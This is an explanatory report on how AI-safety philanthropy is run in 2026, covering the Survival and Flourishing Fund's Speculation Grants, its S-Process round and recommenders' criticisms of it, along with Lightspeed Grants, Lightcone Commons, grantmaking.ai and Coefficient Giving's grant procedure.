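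Recommenders can add an application that has no Speculation Grant, which SFF calls whitelisting. SFF says this is rare, but it seems to have mattered a lot to the Fairness Track in its first year. Of the 80 applicants that got recommendations in 2024, SFF lists nine that had no Speculation Grant. The Fairness Track recommended $1.87 million for eight of them, 83% of its total. The speculators may have seen little value in these projects, or the recommenders may have invited the applicants too late for a speculator to act. Either way, requiring a Speculation Grant would have excluded the projects that received most of the track's money.

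By 2025 this had changed. Only six of the 88 recommended projects had no Speculation Grant, and they got just $5,000 from the Fairness Track. Two of that year's three Fairness recommenders, Solaiman and Gyevnár, were speculators by then, which may have helped the kind of applicants they favoured get in.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants for 2026 that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. That figure covers only applications that reached the recommenders, normally by receiving a Speculation Grant, so it doesn't measure an applicant's chance of getting one. If speculators fund 100 applicants and recommenders whitelist four more, 96% of the evaluated applications have a Speculation Grant, whether 110 people applied or 1,000. Speculators would have funded 91% of applicants in the first case and 10% in the second.

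The entrance test also blurs the programme's original purpose. A recommender in the 2026 round complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that applicants must now explain why they need money quickly even if they don't. Ethan, who runs the company behind SFF, replied that the question is optional and is on the same form as the main application. He said Speculation Grants exist to get money out faster, and that speculators had approved over $8 million in April and May 2026.

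That two-month total is more than all the Speculation Grants to applicants on the 2025 list. It also shows how closely the programme now follows the round's calendar. Applications were due on 22 April, and speculators had until 6 May to approve grants that would count for the main round. Some speculators may wait until applications close to compare all the applicants. After approval, a charity usually gets its money in about 20 working days, though legal checks can add one to three months.

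Applicants can ask for a Speculation Grant at any time of year, but SFF says their chances are generally best while a round is open. If an organisation runs short of money in October, a speculator can still fund it, but won't get any of that budget back until the next round is settled.

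## The 2026 SFF round and its critics

SFF set out to fund a wider range of causes in 2026 than in earlier years. It kept the three tracks from 2025, which it now called the Main Round, and added three "theme rounds" for causes it had seldom supported. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give away $20 million to $40 million in all, with Tallinn as the funder:

| | Estimate ($M) | Recommenders | Applications due | Results due |
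| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main Track | 10–20 | 6 | 22 April | September |
| Freedom Track | 2–4 | 3 | 22 April | September |
| Fairness Track | 2–4 | 3 | 22 April | September |
| Climate change | 2–4 | no figure | 10 June | end of November |
| Animal welfare | 2–4 | no figure | 24 June | end of November |
| Human self-enhancement | 2–4 | no figure | 8 July | end of November |

The estimates for the Freedom and Fairness Tracks were unchanged from 2025, although the Freedom Track directed $14 million that year and the Fairness Track only $1.8 million.

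SFF links each theme to AI, but applicants' work doesn't have to involve it. On climate, SFF considers AI's present effect on the environment tiny but thinks much larger effects, good or bad, are plausible within decades. On animals, it argues that how people treat them now may influence the values AI systems end up with. The human self-enhancement theme covers ways for people to improve their own bodies and minds. SFF hopes that more intelligent humans could keep pace with AI instead of being replaced by it.

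Unlike the tracks, the theme rounds keep their money separate. A Freedom Track recommender can fund anything in the Main Round, while a climate recommender sees only climate applications. This means people who know the subject judge climate projects, but the recommenders don't compare the value of the last dollar spent on climate with that of the last dollar spent on AI safety. Tallinn has to do that himself when he sets the budgets.

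Tallinn's first priority is still the risk that AI kills everyone. Liron Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, describes two kinds of work that Tallinn wants. One would restrict AI, for example through liability laws, speed limits on training runs or a global off switch. The other would improve the outcome if AI arrives anyway, which it may, for example with hardware that can shut down automatically. Shapira was one of the six Main Track recommenders and urged readers to apply as soon as possible. Independent researchers could apply only through a sponsoring charity, so the round did not directly replace the grants that the LTFF used to make to individuals.

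### More money than planned

Searches up to 4 December 2026 found no announcement of results for the Main Round or the theme rounds, though SFF may have published one. The comparison with the plan therefore relies on Manifund's total for the Main Round. That total is $63 million, including $29 million from Moskovitz, and may be an estimate.

If Manifund is right, the Main Round came to more than twice $28 million, the top of SFF's range for the three tracks together. Tallinn's share would be $34 million, close to the 2025 total of $34.92 million reported in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). All of the growth since 2025 would then have come from Moskovitz, whom SFF's plan did not mention.

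SFF has also offered money outside the round. In *AI #189*, Mowshowitz mentions a prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping AI labs inspect each other.

### Thirty hours for 200 applications

A Main Track recommender, whom a fellow recommender calls Zach, published *SFF is very suboptimal* in the summer of 2026, before the funders had made any decisions. Ethan, who runs SFC, the company that operates SFF, replied to many of its points. Zvi Mowshowitz, who was serving for the fourth time, reported on the round that summer in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), a post that promotes Habryka's new S-Process platform. He had a stake in the platform because he was about to become one of its evaluators, who receive a percentage of the money they direct.

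SFF told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but Zach found that the compulsory tasks alone took much longer. In one task, SFF asked recommenders to glance at the top of each of 150 to 200 applications and score from 0 to 4 how much they wanted to investigate it. SFF asked them to spend an hour on this, which allows 18 to 24 seconds per application.

Ethan answered that recommenders had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50. There had been about 120 proposals in 2025, and he said the required work was otherwise the same. If the meetings took as long as in 2024, and the skim really took an hour, a recommender who kept to 30 hours had 20 to 24 minutes to read each of the 50 applications, look into the applicant and draw the curve.

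The extra 80 proposals can't fully explain the shortage of time, because recommenders were already exceeding their required hours. Mowshowitz (2025) says in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he worked well beyond those hours in both 2024 and 2025 and still could not seriously investigate all the promising applicants. In 2026 he felt short of time again, even though he already knew the process and many of the applicants. In some rounds he has spent several times the official 30 hours.

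The table below compares the two years, assuming twelve recommenders and 30 hours each in both. The money for 2026 is Manifund's figure.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | $34.9M | $63M |
| Proposals | about 120 | about 200 |
| Money per proposal | $291,000 | $315,000 |
| Official hours per proposal, all recommenders together | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Money per official hour | $97,000 | $175,000 |

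Funding roughly kept up with the number of proposals, but the recommenders' time did not. If each of the twelve recommenders had formed the minimum of 50 opinions, the average applicant would have received five opinions in 2025 and three in 2026. Three is low for a process whose appeal is that many different people look at each applicant.

Part of the overrun comes from the S-Process. The funders decide at the end how much money goes through each recommender, and Zach noted that this amount is indirectly correlated with the time the recommender has spent. Someone who stops at 30 hours may therefore direct less money than a colleague who continues. Mowshowitz also finds it hard to know where to stop because he may be allocating sums comparable to his lifetime earnings. He reminds himself that funders trust him because he spends his time understanding things and writing about them, and that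 he would lose that trust if he spent it steering grants instead.

SFF itself chose to require every recommender to look at every application. Mowshowitz complained that SFF made recommenders go through all the applications several times, to little purpose, and scattered small tasks over the whole round. Even with extensive notes, he could not keep over 200 applications in his head, and he thought the process was clearly breaking down. As an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, he deals with this by ignoring applications outside his main interests, which the new platform allows. With this approach, an unusual proposal may fall outside everyone's interests and go unread.

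Mowshowitz also ran out of time to update his nonprofit guide for other donors. In July he planned to issue a new edition soon, but by December he had not updated it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Giving Tuesday*).

### Long applications and AI summaries

Zach thinks he read no application in full because they were so long. Recommenders often worked from AI summaries instead. Neither Zach nor Ethan gives an example of a summary that misled anyone, but a summary can make a muddled proposal look clear or leave out an unusual detail that would have excited or alarmed a specialist. If several recommenders read the same summary, they will share its mistakes, and averaging their curves won't remove those mistakes.

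Mowshowitz had found Claude of limited help in 2024, but in 2026 he thought the better tools, including AI ones, helped a lot. He believed recommenders could have saved much more time with better software, more use of AI and more help from human assistants.

Zach would prefer shorter applications that recommenders actually read. Ethan replied that a shorter, simpler form would attract more low-effort applications, which would take attention away from careful ones. SFC was looking for ways to make applying easier without attracting more low-effort applications.

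People disagree about who gives up when a form is long. If it is mostly people with weak projects, the form saves everybody time. Zach thinks it also puts off people with promising projects, who may be the busiest. Nobody has published numbers on this. One person who was used to the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research funder, found SFF's form much easier but noticed many near-duplicate questions. NIH applications can run to over 100 pages.

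Using long forms to filter applicants takes a lot of their time. If this one takes ten hours to complete, the 200 applicants who reached the recommenders spent 2,000 hours on it, while twelve recommenders had 360 official hours for the entire round. The applicants' total would be higher still, because those who failed to get a Speculation Grant filled in the same form. The filter may also be getting weaker, because applicants can now have an AI model write the long answers.

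### Names, bugs and lost notes

Several complaints concerned facts that SFC could check:

| Zach's complaint | Ethan's reply |
| --- | --- |
| AI-generated names for the applications were often confusing or wrong, and often hid the names applicants had chosen. | People assigned the short names by hand. Distinctive ones are hard to find when many organisations have similar names. |
| The software regularly deleted changes. | It logs every edit. The log shows that one of Zach's notes went back to an earlier version and three lost some text. Zach can restore all four. |
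| Bugs at first made it impossible to finish the initial skim. | The bug Ethan knew of affected three proposals, and SFC fixed it within a day of the report. |
| Recommenders had poor ways of dividing up the work. | They did divide it up, using tools for marking interest and claiming proposals. |
| SFF apparently doesn't interview its users. | It does, though more interviews would be valuable. |

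Ethan had better evidence about the names and the lost notes, since he could ask the people who wrote the names and check the log. But his corrections don't fully answer the complaints, because recommenders still had to work with names that at least one of them found confusing, and four damaged notes in one person's account is a bad record for software that people use to give away millions. Ethan accepted that SFC doesn't consistently meet the standard of excellent, bug-free software.

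SFC could fix all of these problems without changing the S-Process, because none of them involve curves or simulated spending. Mowshowitz reported that improvements made during the round were already bringing large gains.

### Curves that did not match their authors' views

The S-Process can't work properly if recommenders misunderstand the curves, because the program turns the curves directly into grants. Zach believes this happened several times. In the clearest case, a smart and experienced recommender entered curves under which no applicant could do anything useful with money beyond $1.7 million. After Zach objected, the recommender changed some of the curves.

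The earlier formula, x = L(1 − c/v), shows how much this can matter. Suppose a recommender really believes that an applicant could use up to $3 million, and that v is 10 and c is 4. A straight-line curve that ends at $3 million leads to a grant of $1.8 million. If the recommender enters $1.7 million as the end point instead, the grant is $1.02 million. The applicant loses $780,000 because of one setting. (The loss would be smaller if the larger grant used up enough of the recommender's budget to raise c.)

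A fellow recommender, who endorsed everything in Zach's post, thought they might be the person in this example and said the limit made more sense in context. They did not explain the context, which may have been the expected budget. SFF estimated that each of the Main Round's twelve recommenders would direct $1.2 million to $2.3 million on average, so few would have reason to consider giving an applicant a third million. But the program locks the curves before anyone knows the budgets, and the average was about $5 million by Manifund's figure.

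Matching pledges caused further confusion. Zach writes that SFF explained the details only at the very end and that several recommenders probably left the settings at their defaults. He suspects that the curves of several recommenders, perhaps most, don't reflect their views on the pledges. He published no curves to support this, but Ethan does not dispute it in his reply.

Large sums could depend on these settings. Under SFF's 2025 calculation, a pledge at the lowest rate could more than triple the curve of an applicant with room to grow, and pledges made up over a quarter of that year's recommendations. Having twelve recommenders protects the funder against individual errors, but if the 2026 defaults were wrong, every recommender who kept them made the same mistake.

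Better training would prevent some of this. The software could also show recommenders what their curves would fund, in dollars, under several possible budgets. But Mowshowitz describes a more fundamental difficulty, which is that a recommender has to express many conflicting considerations as a single value for the next dollar. He doesn't see how to avoid this without making an already complicated process worse.

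One of these considerations is what other funders will do. Zach thinks recommenders pay too little attention to funging with Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. Good Ventures is often happy for other donors not to fund organisations it fully funds, and to support good projects that it can't. Funging became a stranger problem once Moskovitz was paying for part of the round, because some of his money could have replaced money from his own foundation.

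Zach also thinks recommenders should look more closely at an applicant's runway, meaning how long its current money will last. An organisation with three months left needs the next dollar more urgently than one with two years left, but SFF's software doesn't highlight the difference. This is easier to fix than the problem Mowshowitz describes, since SFC could show each applicant's runway next to its curve.

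### Little memory from year to year

Most of the recommenders, including Zach, had never done the job. He says they got little training and by default lacked information about applicants that professional grantmakers have. Nobody was responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. Unlike a programme officer, who may remember that an organisation missed last year's targets, a new recommender may not know that it had any.

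The Survival and Flourishing Fund deliberately changes its recommenders every round, and it tells past grantees to apply again because new recommenders may have different opinions. This gives rejected applicants another chance and keeps any one evaluator from becoming a permanent gatekeeper. Returning recommenders such as Mowshowitz bring some knowledge from earlier rounds, but that knowledge is personal to them.

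SFF could keep the turnover among recommenders and lose less of their knowledge. Its terms already allow it to show an application to evaluators in future rounds, so it could give new recommenders the old applications and any notes that earlier recommenders agreed to share. The new recommenders could then compare what an applicant promised with what it did. This would take more reading, which is a problem when recommenders have no time to read the current applications.

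Zach also thought SFF had chosen several recommenders who were predictably bad for the job. In theory, funders in the S-Process can compensate by sending little money through recommenders they don't trust. But they first have to recognise the bad recommenders, and the time those recommenders spent on applications is still wasted.

### Five months to a decision

Zach points out that applicants' plans and circumstances change in the five months between the Main Round's deadline and its decisions. Some projects can't start or grow until they have at least a year's funding. Speculation Grants are quicker, but Zach thinks they mainly help small projects.

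The S-Process doesn't have to take this long. Lightcone Commons uses the same method and, according to Mowshowitz, planned to make its recommendations about two months after its first deadline. It has since decided that round's grants.

Making the amounts predictable would be harder. Funders set the total and divide it among the recommenders only at the end, so even the recommenders have little idea what an applicant will get. Results can also change greatly between rounds, as MIRI's did from 2024 to 2025. Zach accepts that some uncertainty is inevitable if the funders are to keep control. A foundation can tell a grantee privately, months ahead, that it expects to renew a grant, but SFF can't do so without promising money that the funders haven't yet decided to give.

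### Advocacy projects

SFF also changed its eligibility rules during this period. Zach describes confusing new policies, some meant to avoid funding a large fraction of "advocacy" projects. He thought the policies wasted evaluation time, left various groups uncertain about their prospects and might lead SFF to miss good grants.

The fellow recommender who endorsed Zach's post had planned to write about the issue that concerned them most, but agreed to SFF's suggestion to wait until it had a final policy in September. The recommender did not name the issue, though the rules on advocacy are an obvious candidate. It is unclear whether SFF settled on a policy in September.

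A limit on advocacy would fit poorly with the rest of the 2026 plan. Shapira lists liability laws and speed limits on training runs among Tallinn's priorities, and someone has to persuade governments to adopt them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also invited "policy advocacy" in its climate round and "legislative advocacy" in its animal welfare round. SFF may have had good legal or strategic reasons to treat AI differently, but applicants had to prepare their proposals without knowing those reasons.

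### How bad the critics think it is

Zach considers SFF's decisions moderately good. He guesses that they probably achieve over half the value that a better system could get from the same budget. He based this guess on past rounds and on how the process works, because the funders had not yet decided the 2026 grants.

He also believes that SFF does substantial good, unless it has kept people from starting something better. He likes the basic idea of the S-Process but objects to how SFF carries it out. Mowshowitz thinks Zach's specific criticisms are valid but is still positive overall. He liked his own choices enough to want far more money for them than the round would have available, and he praised SFF for getting recommenders to cooperate and for shutting out people who try to game the system.

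Zach's experience may not be typical. He expected most recommenders to be less pessimistic than he was, but predicted that at least three of the other five Main Track recommenders would report an overall negative experience if SFF surveyed them within a few weeks. One commenter thought the post would harm SFF's reputation and wondered if a private note would have been better. Another gave SFF credit for the post's existence, because they could not recall a foundation's grantmaker ever publicly explaining why the foundation was doing a poor job. SFF's recommenders are temporary and mostly have other work, so they risk less by speaking out than a foundation's staff would.

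Ethan said SFC would collect feedback and interview users as the round finished, then decide which improvements mattered most. Zach doubted that specific suggestions would achieve much. He hoped SFF's funders would switch to Habryka's platform if it proved better.

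## Opening the software to more donors: Lightspeed Grants, Lightcone Commons and grantmaking.ai

Lightcone Commons is Habryka's second attempt to offer the S-Process to donors beyond SFF. The first was Lightspeed Grants, which ran a single round in 2023. Both are projects of Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit he leads, which had already worked on SFF's software with Critch and SFC. A separate project, grantmaking.ai, aims to attract the same donors but doesn't use the S-Process. It publishes applications and reviews on a website so that donors can decide for themselves.

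### Lightspeed Grants

Habryka thought applicants spent too long on complicated forms and then waited months for an answer, often without any news. He blamed part of the delay on "donor-chicken", in which each donor waits to see whether another will pay first. When Lightspeed Grants opened in June 2023, it promised a form that took one or two hours and an answer within 60 days. Applicants who wanted an answer within 14 days could ask for a "venture grant" from one of SFF's speculators, who could spend their existing budgets on Lightspeed applicants. Individuals could apply without a charity's backing. About five evaluators judged the applications, and Tallinn was the main funder of the planned $5 million.

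The evaluators drew curves, as in SFF's rounds, but Lightspeed had a different way of combining them:

1. The program works out what each evaluator would fund if nobody else took part.
2. Where several evaluators have paid for the same part of a grant, it refunds the excess. If four evaluators each give an applicant the same first $1,000, each gets back $750.
3. It spends each evaluator's refund on whatever that person would fund next.
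4. It repeats these steps until there is almost nothing left to refund.

The difference matters when two evaluators want the same project but rank it differently. Suppose Alice and Bob have $100,000 each. Alice would give $80,000 to X, then $40,000 to W, then the rest to V. Bob would give $40,000 to W and the rest to Z.

| | SFF's turn-taking | Refunds | Refunds, if Alice leaves W off her list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
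| X | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| W | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| V | $0 + $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Z | $60,000 | $80,000 | $60,000 |

Under turn-taking, Bob has paid for all of W before Alice gets to it, so she spends her last $20,000 on V. With refunds, Alice pays for half of W, so Bob has another $20,000 for Z. This is fairer to Bob, but Alice can still give V the $20,000 by pretending she doesn't want W. SFF's recommenders could already gain by hiding support for a shared favourite. With refunds, an evaluator can also gain by hiding support for a project further down the list.

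The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) published Lightspeed's results together with those of its own second round that year. Tallinn was the largest funder of both, and the applicants were similar, but the evaluators were different. Lightspeed decided first, and SFF took Lightspeed's grants into account when deciding its own.

| | Recommended | Grants | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lightspeed Grants | $9.62M | 95 | $101,000 |
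| SFF's own round | $9.16M | 34 | $269,000 |

SFF's announced total of $21.29 million also includes $2.51 million from Speculation Grants and a gift by Tallinn to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which went beyond what the two rounds recommended. Lightspeed recommended nearly twice its planned budget, with about $5.7 million in a first tranche and the rest in a second. About half its grants were for $55,000 or less, so it reached many projects smaller than those SFF usually funds.

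Lightspeed never ran a second round. Habryka said in the forum thread *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again?* that the work hadn't seemed to pay well, and that it was awkward to distribute millions of dollars while FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, was suing Lightcone. The round had taken about eight months of staff time and required honorariums of $20,000 for five evaluators. He wanted to start again but didn't know whether he could make it sustainable.

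### Why Habryka started again

Habryka thinks most rich people can't find anyone they trust to give away their money. In a conversation with Chen before the launch, he described a donor who considers starting a foundation, imagines handing most of a fortune to a stranger, and ends up hiring an old friend. The friend may be honest but know little about the field. An S-Process round requires less trust because donors see the proposed grants before paying for them. It also supplies them with applications, so they don't have to build an organisation to find projects.

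He was also unhappy with SFF, which he considers too cautious and too opinionated about what it will fund. Its decision in 2026 to block Speculation Grants to all advocacy organisations pushed him to act. By his account, SFF had in effect told about 25 organisations that they would get money through the usual process, then changed its mind. He guessed that this delayed grants worth between $3 million and $10 million. He is building an alternative, which may bias his account, but it fits Zach's complaint about confusing new rules on advocacy.

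### Joining as a donor

The announcement of Lightcone Commons invites anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year to take part. A donor first has a call with Habryka, who wants to be sure they will treat applicants' information carefully and are reasonably likely to give at least $50,000 in the round. They don't have to promise any money at that stage. Habryka listed these tentative pledges for the first round:

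| Funder | Pledge |
| --- | --- |
| Jaan Tallinn | $10M, if others give $10M |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5M |
| Anonymous donor | $3M or more |
| Another anonymous donor | $2M or more |
| LTFF | about $2M |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) | about $2M |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $100,000 |

These add up to about $24 million. Tallinn's condition made Moskovitz's contribution important, because the other pledges totaled only about $9.3 million at their stated minimums. Moskovitz would give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well.

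By mid-November, Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy* advertised a report on the first round's grants. Manifund's November bulletin puts the platform's expected total for 2026 at $45 million, nearly twice the July pledges. That figure may be an estimate, but if it is right, the first round probably grew a great deal, because the second wasn't due to finish until January.

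Habryka suggests that a donor who brings a trusted evaluator could decide in two or three hours. He suggests about ten hours for others to read the evaluators' work and watch their debates, or about 50 to choose projects without an evaluator. At the end, each donor sets a total to give and an order of preference. If anyone changes theirs, the others can respond, and the round finishes only when every donor approves their own list of grants. Donors then have two months to pay, and any who don't can't take part again.

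Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, and Lightcone charges another 3%. On a $20 million round, Lightcone would receive $600,000 before any discounts for large donors. That income might address a concern raised by one of Mowshowitz's readers, who asked how Lightcone could coordinate other people's giving when it always seemed close to bankruptcy itself. The standard fees total 5%, the same share Habryka used in his talk with Chen as an example of what a rich donor fears losing to a dishonest adviser, although donors know about these fees in advance.

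### Who pays for a shared choice

Lightcone Commons splits the cost when several people want to fund the same project. It uses the idea behind Lightspeed's refunds, but people pay in proportion to their budgets instead of equally. If one donor wants a project to receive up to $100,000 and another wants it to receive up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second donor pays the other $50,000. Evaluators who get budgets from donors share costs in the same way.

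This can spread a small donor's money across a surprisingly large number of projects. Suppose one donor has $10 million, another has $200,000, and both want to give a project $100,000. The small donor pays about $2,000. If the large donor would fund everything on the small donor's list, the small donor would spend the full $200,000 only if the list contained $10.2 million of projects. Small donors therefore mostly affect projects that large donors wouldn't fund. This is also why Habryka tells evaluators to rank far more projects than their own budgets would cover.

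It is a little unclear how far this departs from SFF's rule. Habryka tells former SFF recommenders that the basic process is the same, and Zvi Mowshowitz describes it as turn-taking. But turn-taking doesn't generally split costs in proportion to budgets, as the case of Alice and Bob shows. If Lightcone's program follows the announced rule, an evaluator will sometimes pay for part of a project that SFF's program would have left entirely to someone else.

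Neither method can show whether two grants make sense together. Lightcone Commons' *Apply* warns applicants not to submit two proposals if they could carry out only one, because different donors might fund both.

### How evaluators get their budgets

Habryka chooses evaluators, and donors can bring in others. For the first round, Habryka named himself, Mowshowitz, Yafah Edelman of the research group Epoch AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, Caleb Parikh, and the blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand. Donors rank the evaluators much as evaluators rank projects. A donor might send all her money through Edelman until she thinks Edelman's next choice is no better than Soares's, then divide the rest between them.

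At least four of the seven had already helped give away money through SFF or the LTFF. Habryka also hoped to recruit people from other organisations, which would make shared mistakes less likely. But donors will probably find it easiest to trust evaluators who are already well known.

Habryka expects evaluators to spend 40 to 50 hours getting started and 20 to 30 more on each quarterly round. Someone who directed $2 million in their first round would earn a $40,000 fee, or at least $500 an hour if the work took 80 hours or less. The fee gives busy people a reason to take part. It also rewards them for attracting more money, and they lose income if they tell donors that their best ideas have run out, so donors have to judge that for themselves.

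Habryka's announcement doesn't describe a vote on conflicts of interest like SFF's, and no donor or evaluator can block another's grant. He argues that without vetoes, people who disagree strongly can still share the cost of projects they all like. A donor who dislikes an evaluator's choices can send money elsewhere, but can't stop that evaluator from using other donors' money to fund friends.

### Shorter forms and fewer required readings

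The application asks about the project, how it would use the money, who is involved, and some practical details. Applicants can edit it after submitting it. Lightcone has also imported recent applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. It accepts individuals, companies and organisations outside the United States, though Habryka has found it nearly impossible to send grants to Russia and India. An Indian researcher suggested a contract for services instead of a grant, and Habryka said he would look into it.

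He dropped several of SFF's requirements:

- An application doesn't need a Speculation Grant to compete on equal terms.
- Evaluators don't have to attend meetings or look at every application.
- A matching pledge doesn't trigger a special calculation. Evaluators decide for themselves whether it makes a grant more valuable.
- There are no separate tracks or theme rounds, but donors can advertise for particular kinds of work. The nonprofit Ought, for example, sponsors an Epistemics Fund, and Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* enters its applicants in the standard round too.

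These changes save time, but they give more influence to whoever sorts the applications first. Lightcone's staff read each application as it arrives and rate it from one to five stars. A commenter asked whether the staff would be checking that applications were clear and complete or deciding which projects were good. It may be hard to check applications without also judging the projects. If evaluators can ignore most of a list of thousands, a project with one star may never get another reader.

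The first round gave evaluators two months between the application deadline and the announcement of results. Someone who applied a day late would wait about five months for the next results, which another commenter thought far too slow. Habryka replied that only the first round would close applications so long before announcing results. He hoped to switch to monthly rounds in early 2027, with most decisions made in two or three weeks.

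Like SFF's speculators, "direct grantors" can pay urgent applicants sooner. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $30,000, $10,000 of the award refills the grantor's budget and the project gets the other $20,000. Unlike an SFF speculator, the grantor gets the whole sum back whenever the round awards at least that much. Donors may also add money for especially good grants or refund part of a grant that narrowly missed an award.

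### Pressure on evaluators

Mowshowitz worried that the job could damage his and the other evaluators' judgement. He writes about AI for a living, and his usefulness as an evaluator depends on hearing what people really think. People who want money may flatter him, hide bad news or stop criticising his views. He may also find it harder to criticise someone whose project he has just funded. None of this had happened to him through SFF, so he had become less worried, but he intended to keep watching for it.

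Lightcone Commons may be a harder test of this. Its evaluators can stay from round to round, and they do better if donors know who they are. They can use pseudonyms, but Habryka warns that new donors will probably give pseudonymous evaluators less money. Mowshowitz expects rich newcomers to face a similar problem, since people may treat them differently once they start giving money away.

He also thinks that attempts to game the S-Process will be obvious, and that Lightcone's evaluators will have to cooperate as well as SFF's have. This could be harder with many donors. Habryka relies on the funder, who acts last, to penalise evaluators who game the system. But donors can now leave good projects for one another to pay for, as Alice did to Bob, and no single funder sits above them to notice. The other donors can change their plans in response, or Habryka can remove someone from the round,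 which he would do only if the donors kept changing their lists without settling.

### The expected wave of new donors

Both projects are preparing for donors who made their money from AI companies. Mowshowitz expects a lot of new giving from people who can sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The team behind grantmaking.ai expects billions of dollars, partly from employees of AI labs, and thinks there are too few grantmakers to spend it well. Neither gives a calculation. Shareholders may sell slowly, give to other causes or give nothing.

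Some of this wealth already belongs to the field's largest donors. Tuna and Moskovitz put their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. The shares were worth perhaps $500 million, by an estimate from that November. Tuna said the move would let them give away any large gain and remove the appearance of a conflict of interest. Employees who keep their shares will appear to have the same conflict if an evaluator recommends a group that wants to slow their company down.

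Mowshowitz thinks that, without help, new donors will favour safe, familiar projects or rely on cautious organisations that all make the same mistakes. He expects some to fall for people who are good at exploiting the rich and others to put off giving for years. Lightcone Commons gives donors a choice of advisers, but its first round was designed for a small group. If 500 donors joined, Habryka would have to make 500 introductory calls, and any donor could reopen the final allocation by changing their mind. Habryka also expects evaluators to share less of their work if many more donors join.

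### grantmaking.ai

The platform grantmaking.ai is closer to a directory than a fund. Its team uses public information to create a page for each organisation, researcher or project working on catastrophic risks from AI. Those listed can take over their pages and add how much money they have left, what they need and where else they have applied. Experienced reviewers name their favourite projects and explain why, and other users can comment or endorse them. The team wants a new donor with $500,000 to be able to find, say, 15 projects that several trusted people like and that still need money.

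The grantmaking.ai team tested the idea with a $1 million round, which Brooks (2026) announced on 29 June in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*. Grants would be between $5,000 and $50,000, a size that the team thinks large funders find too expensive to assess. Anton Makiievskyi started the project and supplied the money, Matt Brooks built the site, and Chen advised them. The team set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away. The remaining $900,000 could pay for between 18 and 180 grants.

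Manifund (2026), which handled the payments, names three reviewers:

- **Gavin Leech**, co-founder of Arb Research, who wanted critiques, tests of AI models and strange ideas that might be good.
- **Ryan Kidd**, who runs MATS, the mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers.
- **Marcus Abramovitch**, a trader and poker player who has given more than $1.5 million to charity.

Applicants did not need a legal entity, and winners had to post an update every three months. The reviewers aimed to decide by 28 July. Neither the launch post nor Manifund's page for the round lists the winners, so it is unclear whether the reviewers met the deadline or how much of the $1 million they gave. Since Lightcone Commons imported live applications from the site, some applicants had a second chance at funding in the autumn. The team hoped to give away about $1 million a month if the test went well.

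The plan was to publish applications, reviews and decisions, apart from some sensitive details. Outsiders could then see which projects got no funding, which SFF leaves out of its lists, and check later whether any of them did well. But one commenter worried that public reviews would lead reviewers to follow the first few comments or favour famous names, and suggested collecting each reviewer's opinion privately first. The team had considered preventing reviewers from seeing each other's scores but decided against it for this round. Lightcone Commons has a similar risk, because every evaluator can see the others' rankings by default.

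A volunteer who worked on AI safety around a full-time job pointed out another problem. He said $5,000 would make no difference to him, but enough money to quit his job might, so he wanted donors to make pledges that counted only if the total was high enough. The team told him to ask for the full amount he would need. That works if one donor will pay for everything, but the site had no way for several donors to reach such a threshold together.

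### What software and language models do

On Lightcone Commons, the program simulates the grants, splits the costs and recalculates both whenever someone changes a ranking or a budget. People still decide which projects are good, which evaluators to trust and how much to give. Staff also decide which applications look promising enough to bring to evaluators' attention.

Lightcone gives each evaluator a generous allowance for using language models, along with tools for assessing applicants, but doesn't prescribe a method. An evaluator could have a model check a budget or compare 50 applications. Each application also comes with a score from Pangram, a tool that estimates whether an AI wrote the text. A high score doesn't show that a project is bad, and it may count unfairly against someone who used a model to improve their English.

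Habryka told Chen that every SFF round has included an AI recommender alongside the human ones. SFC also used AI in several other ways in 2026, such as suggesting improvements to recommenders' notes, using a checklist based on notes that had proved useful before. Habryka disliked what he had heard of this system and planned to build Lightcone's tools from scratch. The grantmaking.ai team hopes that AI models will eventually keep applicants' pages up to date, sort new applications and warn donors when a project is about to run out of money.

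## Programme officers at a foundation: Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It relies on full-time staff to find and investigate projects and stay in touch with them afterwards. One employee, usually a programme officer who specialises in the field, leads the work on each grant. Senior colleagues then approve or reject that grant, rather than comparing 200 applications side by side as SFF's recommenders do.

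### From first conversation to payment

Suppose a programme officer hears about a promising group that tests AI models. Under the usual procedure in Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a grant to the group would go through five stages:

1. The officer talks to the group and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they aren't interested, the officer stops before asking the group for detailed information.
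2. The officer studies the plan, its likely problems and what the group would do with grants of different sizes. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the group's time. Complex grants usually take four to six months.
3. The officer writes a longer case for the grant and discusses it with their manager and senior leaders. They often decide within one or two weeks.
4. Coefficient Giving recommends the grant to an organisation that holds the money, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which does legal checks and formally decides. Over 99.5% of the grants that reach this stage have gone through.
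5. The officer asks for news, commonly every six months, and investigates again if the group wants a renewal.

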